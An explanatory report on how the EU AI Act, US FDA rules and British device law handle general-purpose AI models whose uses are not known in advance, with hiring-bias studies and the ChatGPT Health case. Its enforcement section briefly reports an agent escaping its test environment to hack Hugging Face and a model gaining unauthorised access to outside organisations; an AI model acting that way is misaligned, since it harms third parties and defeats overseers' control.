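# Regulating general-purpose AI models when their uses are not known in advance

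## What general-purpose models are and why their uses are hard to foresee

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model can draft an email, screen a job applicant, write software or advise somebody with chest pain. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) does not list these uses before release and could not list them all. This is awkward for regulators because most AI laws and tests start from a known use.

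Recital 97, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces this generality to self-supervised training, in which developers hide words in a huge body of text and train the model to fill them in. To do that for arbitrary sentences, a model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, and it can then use the same representation for summarising, coding and many other tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. Another company can later fine-tune the model (train it further on its own examples) without knowing how the provider built it, and the provider need not know what the fine-tuning is for.

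Developers built older models for a particular task. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, a January 2024 commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, uses lending as its example. A lending model has fixed inputs and predicts one thing, such as whether an applicant will repay. People are unlikely to use it to give medical advice, rank coffee shops or draft emails, so a tester can list in advance what might go wrong: bad loans, good applicants turned away, or one group turned away more often than another. To test the model, the developer keeps some past loans with known outcomes out of the training data, runs the model on them and counts the errors, overall and by group. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test has an obvious target, can cover the model's actual uses, and gives the same result when someone else repeats it.

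The contrast is slightly too simple, since landlords and insurers have long used credit scores for their own decisions. Even then, the output is one number about one person, and the possible misuses are few. GPT-4, the commentary's example of the newer kind of model, takes any text as input and has no single right answer to predict. The Brookings commentary concedes that "general-purpose" is an overstatement if it means useful for any task. Its argument requires only that the range of tasks is wide and that the public does not know its full extent. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and the strongest public ones in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

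### Four uses in one hiring process

The uses of a general-purpose model are hard to foresee even in hiring, where dense employment law ought to make them clearest. Brookings named four uses: an employer can have the model rate applicants or summarise interviewers' notes about them, an applicant can have it write a cover letter, and a former boss can have it write a reference. Brookings added that there were other uses it did not know about. Researchers have since tested all four, or close variants of them, and the possible harms have little in common.

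Rating is the use closest to the lending case. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, with 24,024 pairs per model, and asked for a one-word yes or no on whether to offer each applicant a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, passed the White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, two of them only marginally, and four showed no significant gap. The largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, 3.01 points, was in a small model from Meta's Llama family, while a larger Llama model showed no significant gap. This use can therefore be tested, but each result applies only to one version of one model under one prompt. The study also used a bare instruction and switched off step-by-step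 reasoning in the models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and a commercial screening product may do neither.

The best evidence on summaries concerns résumés rather than interview notes. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries, changing only the name on each résumé to signal one of eight combinations of race and gender. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the last sentence, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job, did shift, mostly in rare, extreme cases. When a second model made hiring judgments from the summaries, those shifts made its judgments less stable without consistently disadvantaging any group. An ordinary fairness audit compares group averages, so it can miss cases where an applicant's result depends on the name. All four models date from 2024, and the size of the effect in current models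 is unknown.

AI-written cover letters may do harm that inspecting the letters would not reveal, because each letter can be fine on its own. The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com launched a one-click AI letter writer in April 2023, and Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for jobs around the launch. Workers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job post more closely. Across the market, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers turned to workers' past ratings on the site, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, so it is unclear how much harm this did, but any harm fell largely on people who had not used the tool.

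Reference letters were the use that caused the most worry early on. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) reported ChatGPT letters that described a woman as warm and likable and a man as a natural leader. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-5 for applicants to surgical training, using thirty pairs of prompts that differed only in the name (Hannah or Eric) and the pronouns. The letters matched in length, tone and leadership words, but Hannah's had slightly more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. Mao and colleagues treat these differences as systematic, which seems too strong. They compared about thirty categories, where chance alone would produce one or two "significant" results. When they renamed everyone Alex and varied only the pronouns,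 none of the three differences recurred and a different one appeared. With only thirty pairs, the study could also easily have missed a small real effect.

Two uses of the same model can also interact. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before AI writing tools were common, had several models produce their own versions, and used the same models as screeners. Most of the models favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. These are simulations, and simple fixes (an instruction to ignore who wrote the résumé, or a vote that includes smaller models) cut the preference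 by 17% to 63%. But testers would miss this effect if they only swapped names on human-written résumés or only read the writing tool's output.

Some of this was foreseeable. Brookings named the four uses in early 2024, and the tests followed within about two years. But readers could not learn from the commentary how often each use happens, or that trouble could arise between an applicant's model and an employer's.

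### Who knows what along the supply chain

The uses of general-purpose models are hard to foresee partly because different organisations hold the relevant knowledge. Distinguishing models from systems makes it easier to follow a model from one organisation to the next. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which people or other software can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content.

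The distinction between a model and the system built on it matters when something goes wrong. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because parts of their system had elicited the output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. Service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that these changed the service and that the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

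Suppose a provider trains a model, a software firm builds a recruitment product on it, an employer buys the product, and a recruiter uses it to sort applications.

The provider knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) explains that how much the provider knows about the model's use depends on how it releases the model. If the software firm sends its requests through an API, the interface to a model that runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can log them, look for patterns of misuse, cut off access and update the model for everyone. If the provider publishes the model for download, it may have no further contact with the software firm, and it cannot take the copies back. Even full logs give only a partial view of use, because a request to summarise a résumé does not show whether a recruiter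 reads the summary carefully or rejects the bottom half of applicants without reading theirs.

The software firm is the downstream developer. It chooses the use, so it knows the product is for hiring. It can fine-tune the model, write the standing instructions that go with every request (the system prompt), add filters, and test the result on real applications. Through an API, however, it may have little power to examine or retrain the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that if a firm must explain its product's decisions but cannot probe the model, it has to base its explanation on those it gets from upstream, which can become less accurate with each step. With a downloaded model, the firm can inspect and change the parameters directly if it has the computing power to run the model. The EU AI Act also makes this firm a provider, because it puts a system on the market under its own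 name.

The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It knows the vacancies, the applicants and what its recruiters do with a rating. It can decide whether a person reviews each rejection, and it can stop using the product. It usually knows much less about the model and system prompts behind the product. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt and sees only that one, although the prompts act together on the output. The employer may also not learn that its supplier has moved to a newer model, and Gao and colleagues found that this change alone could reverse the direction of a bias.

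The recruiter is the end user, the last in the chain, who knows exactly what the request is for but can change little besides its wording. An applicant using a chatbot to write a letter at home is also an end user, but that chain can be much shorter because the provider may run the chatbot itself, without a separate deployer. The applicant being rated knows the least, and may not know that a model was involved.

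*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why firms in an AI supply chain often do not tell each other about risks. Firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A firm may also be unaware that it has created a risk. And some risks come from the combination of several firms' technology, so no firm has the knowledge to pass on until someone uses the product. The chains are also hard to see from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 model providers, and found about 9,700 linked organisations. The real network is larger, because private deals do not show up in such a search.

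### Rules by use, tests by benchmark

One response is to regulate AI by sector or by use instead of regulating the model itself. Existing agencies would each oversee AI in their own field, such as airlines or medicine. *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants a central regulator, says NVIDIA and IBM have suggested this approach. It argues against the approach because a general-purpose model brings risks that belong to no sector, such as misuse across many fields at once. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a 2023 German policy brief from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, also warns that products inherit the flaws of the model underneath, so one flaw can reach thousands of products.

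Wang and colleagues mostly favor regulating uses. A rule for the model cannot account for anything specific to hiring, medicine or children's stories, so the regulator has to rely on technical features such as the computing power used in training. These are easy to measure but are poor indicators of most harms. Wang and colleagues would reserve such rules for severe risks that use-based rules cannot practically address. The hiring example offers some support for both approaches. A biased screener clearly falls to whoever enforces employment law, but no regulator is obviously responsible for a cover letter written by a home chatbot, or for the bias that appears when an applicant and an employer happen to use the same model. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches, with separate duties for general-purpose models and rules for systems that depend largely on intended purpose, the use a provider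 states for a product.

Regulating the model itself requires testing it, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Because general-purpose models have no single intended task, benchmark designers test broad abilities such as reasoning or language understanding and hope that the scores carry over to the tasks people bring. Wang and colleagues call that link "often quite tenuous". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for this problem, in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

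Which uses occur, and in what proportions, is easily confused with a separate question, whether a test predicts what happens in a given use. An agency could have a perfect record of what people ask a model and still not know whether the answers help them. Similarly, an excellent test of résumé rating wouldn't tell a laboratory whether ten employers or ten thousand rate résumés that way. Evidence about uses comes largely from companies' usage records, while evidence about tests comes largely from experiments. Brookings asked companies and agencies to report how people use the models, which would help testers decide what to test but wouldn't show whether their tests work.

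## How the EU AI Act handles a model with no fixed purpose

The EU AI Act borrows its basic method from European product-safety law. A manufacturer states what its product is for, and that stated use determines the risk class, which determines what the manufacturer must do before selling the product. The Act calls an AI system's stated use its "intended purpose". Under Article 3(12), this includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and a regulator looks for it in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. The definition does not include how customers actually use the system.

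The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The lowest covers most AI, which carries almost no duties. The next level up requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The remaining level, high risk, carries most of the Act's obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment (the Commission's example is robot-assisted surgery). It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and scoring credit.

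According to WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of law firm Wilson Sonsini, the provider of a high-risk system must run risk- and quality-management systems, control the quality of its training data, write detailed technical documentation, give deployers instructions, enter the system in a public EU database and monitor it after sale. The provider itself decides whether its system is high-risk, and a national authority can check that decision.

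The Act's list of high-risk uses works tolerably well for a single-purpose product such as a résumé scorer, which is clearly on the list. But a model can also be used in hiring to write cover letters for applicants, which is not on the list, or to summarise documents for recruiters, which may be exempt as a narrow or preparatory task. WSGR Data Advisor illustrates this exemption with a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. Whether a summariser deserves the exemption is debatable, since Nghiem and colleagues found that changing the name altered the sentence that assessed an applicant's fit.

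### Why a chatbot did not fit the 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council (the governments of the member states) and the Parliament added that chapter during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The original scheme could treat a general chatbot in two ways, both bad. If the provider stated no purpose beyond answering questions, the chatbot matched nothing on the list and the high-risk duties did not apply, even if a thousand employers were using it to rank applicants. If the law counted every use the chatbot could serve, the provider would have to prepare for hiring, exams, credit and every other use on the list before release, with separate data and tests for each.

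The 2021 text also left a gap further down the supply chain. Article 28 passed the provider's duties to a company that changed a system's purpose, but only if the system was already high-risk, so it did not cover an employer that turned an ordinary chatbot into an applicant screener.

In December 2022 the Council proposed extending the high-risk requirements, in adapted form, to any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use. A provider would have been exempt if it excluded all such uses in good faith. The final Act replaced that approach with separate rules for the models themselves, but the argument about exclusions returned in 2026.

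### A separate track for models

According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. Nobody has a good direct measure of capability, so the law uses training computation instead, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one. According to the CADE Project's summary, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the higher threshold. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies such a model as having systemic risk.

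Training compute can be estimated without knowing how a model will be used. A common approximation is 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just under the lower threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the higher one.

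The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold. The criteria in the Act's recitals include the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of its business and end users. The number of users is about as close as the model rules come to measuring use, and it doesn't show what those users do with the model.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. The information for downstream companies must cover the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into, so the provider still has to describe some sort of purpose. That description can be very broad,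 and it does not place the model in a risk class.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that most large providers use to show compliance, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A laboratory can study these severe risks without knowing who the customer is. Bias in résumé ranking is not among the four, so a provider can evaluate its model properly without ever testing for it.

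### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

Under the Act, only systems can be high-risk, not models on their own. But a chatbot is a system, so it raises the same problem as in 2021, which is how to determine the intended purpose of a product that its maker sells for nearly everything.

According to paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

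Three companies might each sell a chat assistant built on the same model, and a recruiter could paste fifty résumés into any of the three assistants and ask for a ranking.

If a company advertises its assistant for any task at work and sets no limits, its intended purpose under paragraph 12 includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and any other use on the high-risk list that the model can plausibly perform. That makes the assistant high-risk. The company probably could not comply in any serious way, because a bias test on résumés does not show whether the assistant marks exams fairly. In practice, the rule would push the company to state limits on the assistant's use.

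Another company's terms forbid using its assistant in recruitment, but its website features a satisfied customer whose HR department uses it to shortlist applicants. Because the marketing promotes this use, the disclaimer fails and the system is clearly high-risk, at least for hiring.

The remaining company names the uses it excludes and repeats them in its terms, manual, sales materials and technical documents. Its assistant also refuses to rank applicants. This system is not high-risk. The draft requires the company to describe its limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. It does not strictly require a technical block, though a block would make the exclusion far more credible. If a recruiter uses a prompt to get round the refusal, that is misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose.

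A less clear case is a provider that allows hiring uses only if a person reviews each result. This probably doesn't count as excluding those uses, since WSGR Data Advisor reads the draft as covering systems that merely support a human recruiter's decision.

Foreseeable high-risk uses help determine the purpose only when the provider has left it open. If the provider has properly excluded those uses, they count only as misuse. This is a sensible way to stop companies from profiting from vagueness, but two assistants that behave almost identically can land in different risk classes because of their providers' paperwork. Paragraph 12 does not make usage records a criterion, though a provider whose records showed thousands of résumé rankings a week might find its exclusion harder to defend.

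It is also doubtful whether a court would accept the Commission's reading. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a company that calls its product useful for everything has arguably specified nothing. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies where such output is the intended purpose, and also where it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Critics can argue that legislators would have included a similar foreseeability test in the high-risk list if they had wanted one to apply there. The Commission could reply that an advertisement promising a product can do everything would ordinarily be read as including hiring.

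The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. They are also not final. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

### Who becomes the provider when the purpose changes

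Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition expressly covers companies that give a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, which closes the gap in the 2021 text.

A software firm that sells its own recruitment product is already a provider. Article 25 matters more for an employer that licenses a general assistant, gives it a standing instruction to score applicants, and rolls it out to its recruiters. That employer has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and must now meet duties designed for manufacturers. It is much less clear whether one recruiter pasting résumés into the assistant has the same effect. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

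Once the duties move to another company, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments define this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, and they make refusal punishable by fines. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

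A provider that sets real limits on how its assistant may be used therefore keeps it out of the high-risk class and owes no help under this rule to a customer who ignores those limits. The customer has to document a system whose training it knows nothing about. This may be fair to a provider that prohibited the use, but it leaves the duties with the organisation least able to carry them out. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its AI model or components, with no exception for excluded uses. The Act does not specify how the two rules interact.

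Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a *model* when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test applies only to downstream companies, so a model retrained by its original developer is still legally the same model.

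Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. If the recruitment firm fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation on 100,000 résumés of 1,000 tokens each, the same approximation gives 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about six millionths of the original training compute. If a company did exceed the threshold, its documentation and copyright duties would cover only its own modification. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a company that modifies a model with systemic risk to that extent takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

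Under the EU AI Act, an organisation can become a provider through either the purpose it gives a system or the computation it uses to modify a model. An employer can become the provider of a high-risk system by writing a paragraph of instructions, without training the model. A laboratory could become a model provider by spending months and millions of euros retraining a model, without choosing a particular use for it.

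### What applies after the 2026 amendments

The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

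Paragraph 12 therefore interprets duties that nobody yet has to meet. A system lawfully on the market before the new dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A chat assistant that gets a new underlying model every few months will probably not keep this exemption for long, but the law does not specify how big a model update must be to count as a significant design change.

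The schedule for the model rules did not change. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce a risk, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in serious cases, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

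The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive charge of systems, such as ChatGPT, where the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. Exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. For systems in its charge, the Office can inspect premises, order access and require a company to keep data it needs for an investigation, which could presumably include usage records.

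This arrangement makes sense for a general assistant, because one authority sees both the model's test results and the product. It helps less when other firms build products on the model. National authorities still supervise a recruitment product from an independent software firm, even if it runs on the same model as ChatGPT, and they also supervise an employer that uses ChatGPT directly. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which national contact point would handle market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025.

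### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Office also opened a channel through which downstream companies can complain about a model provider. A Spanish technology blog, TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and mentions a second set of questions on copyright and training data.

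Two incidents that summer made the letters urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

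In a speech on 14 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described requests about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", but named no companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after the Office found that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. Reports up to early December describe requests and warnings, but no fines or recalls.

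The AI Act's rules for models contain no list of uses. Yet within weeks of gaining its powers, the AI Office was asking providers what they do to find out about their models' uses, which is Virkkunen's third topic.

### Do the two tracks repair the Act?

Legal scholars disagreed about general-purpose AI before the Act was final. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that such systems do not fit the Act's logic because nobody builds them for a specific context and people can use them on an unprecedented scale. Without a specific context, a law that classifies products by purpose has no basis for classifying these systems.

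Defenders of the final Act can answer that its rules for general-purpose models do not depend on a purpose. The rules impose duties before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and they apply to the company that can fix the inherited flaws that worried Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. This answer seems right for severe risks, because it is reasonable to ask a developer whether its model can help somebody build a weapon. But most of the uses on the high-risk list raise questions about particular applicants, pupils or borrowers, and the rules for models mostly leave those questions to others.

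Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer took nearly the opposite approach in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They wanted the law to focus on concrete high-risk applications and set only minimum standards for the model itself, because a developer cannot realistically manage the risks of every possible use. The final Act is fairly close to this, with light duties for most models and heavy ones for whoever chooses the sensitive use. Paragraph 12 departs from this division, since it would make the provider of an unrestricted assistant responsible for every use on the high-risk list. The Commission's best defence is that the provider can avoid this by setting honest limits on use. That is true, but it makes general-purpose products less general, so it does not quite solve the problem of regulating them.

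The Act partly addresses Wang and colleagues' objection to using computation as a measure. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can change the thresholds by secondary legislation or designate a smaller model on other grounds. These provisions can correct a threshold that picks out the wrong models, but the threshold was never meant to provide information about uses such as hiring or medical advice, and the provisions cannot make it do so.

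The complaint about knowledge is harder to answer, because Article 25 puts the duties on the company that chose the use, which often cannot see inside the model. To address this, every model provider must give downstream developers documentation, and there is a new duty, backed by fines, to share known failures and give access for testing. This could work fairly well for a software firm with a contract and its own engineers. An employer that repurposes a chatbot against the chatbot provider's stated limits gets much less help, and may not even realise that it has become a provider itself.

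On balance, the two tracks fix more of the 2021 scheme than its early critics expected. They cover dangerous capabilities and purpose-built products. They are weakest for a general assistant that people use directly for sensitive work, with no company in between to declare a purpose. How the Act treats that product depends on how the provider describes it and on a draft paragraph that the Commission has yet to adopt and no court has examined.

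## Sector rules and the cases that tested them

The EU AI Act adds to older laws for particular fields, and in the United States most regulation of AI comes from such laws. Each law applies only when a particular fact is present. Medical-device law depends on what a product's maker intends it to do, much like the EU's high-risk list. Lending law depends on whether a lender refused somebody credit, whatever software the lender used. A general chatbot can easily fall outside a law that depends on its maker's intention. Lenders and employers that use one still have the duties that depend on their own conduct, but using it can leave them unable to carry those duties out.

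### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress excluded some software from this definition in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, and it must work from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines. It must also give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

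Suppose a patient tells a chatbot about chest pain that began this morning and asks what to do. The exclusion does not cover the answer, because the FDA explicitly says that software recommending care to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Even if a doctor were asking, the urgency would rule out the exclusion, because the FDA considers a professional facing a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. If a doctor asked the same chatbot about a patient's long-term heart risk, based on weight, smoking and blood pressure, the exclusion might apply. It would no longer apply if the doctor uploaded the patient's heart tracing. The guidance sorts software by function, and makers normally design functions one at a time, but whether the exclusion covers a chatbot can change from one message to the next.

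A separate policy covers low-risk wellness products. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app can promote sleep, fitness or stress relief, and its maker can claim that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The policy does not cover an app whose advertising, interface or functionality includes treatment guidance, diagnostic thresholds or prompts to take specific clinical action. A chatbot that says the pain may be angina and tells the user to call an ambulance is well outside the policy. The FDA revised both policies on 6 January 2026 and reissued the one on decision support later that month. It did not ask for public comment on the 6 January versions, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of that size.

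Neither exemption fits the chest-pain answer, so an ordinary chatbot stays outside device law only if its maker does not intend it as a medical product. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, FDA accepted that developers do not generally intend foundation models (general-purpose models) as devices. It also admitted that it may struggle to classify a device whose intended use is not well defined.

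In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox Business that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to products that are "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" (*FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He said the agency would guard against major safety concerns but would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result. His remarks described how the FDA planned to enforce the law but did not change the definition of a device, so a later commissioner could enforce it more strictly.

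### ChatGPT Health in the United States and Britain

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA revised its guidance. Users can upload their medical records, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. As Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) explains, the US health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover consumer health apps such as this one, although OpenAI promised extra protections and excludes health conversations from training by default.

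In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer should not keep a chatbot from being regulated as a medical device. The FDA can look beyond a maker's marketing for evidence of intended use, including the product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about actual use. They reason that people will obviously ask about a lingering cough or a strange blemish, so OpenAI's decision not to block such questions is part of the design and shows what the company intends.

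Their claims about what OpenAI knows are well supported. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's service terms, which also disclaim diagnosis and treatment, with its launch announcement, in which OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. In an OpenAI survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, 55% of US adults who had recently used AI to manage their health had used it to check or explore symptoms.

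But knowing about a use is different from intending it. Under the FDA's own regulation on intended use, a firm's knowledge that clinicians use a lawfully marketed device in an unapproved way is not enough on its own to show that the firm intends that use. That provision was not written for consumer chatbots, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning. The argument from missing safeguards is also broad enough to make ordinary ChatGPT a medical device, and perhaps any search engine that returns a page about chest pain. Martin and Peile have a better case when they argue that OpenAI set this product apart by building it for health and connecting it to patients' records.

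Nobody has tested the argument officially. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in late summer 2026 that commercial chatbots were in practice outside the FDA's purview, and that none of the more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorised used generative AI. The case therefore shows that a company can sell a health chatbot nationally without FDA review, but not that the product is legally exempt, because the FDA may have chosen not to act. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* describes a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated more than half of the emergencies. That finding matters for safety, but it would not settle whether the product is exempt, because the legal definition depends on purpose rather than performance.

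British law uses a similar definition, but the regulator interprets it less generously. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claim, but probably is one if the developer adapts or directs it toward medical purposes. ChatGPT Health seems much closer to the second case. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in January that it would not offer the product in the UK or the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures. This suggests that sector rules can change what a company sells, though device law may not be the only reason, because storing medical records also raises data-protection questions.

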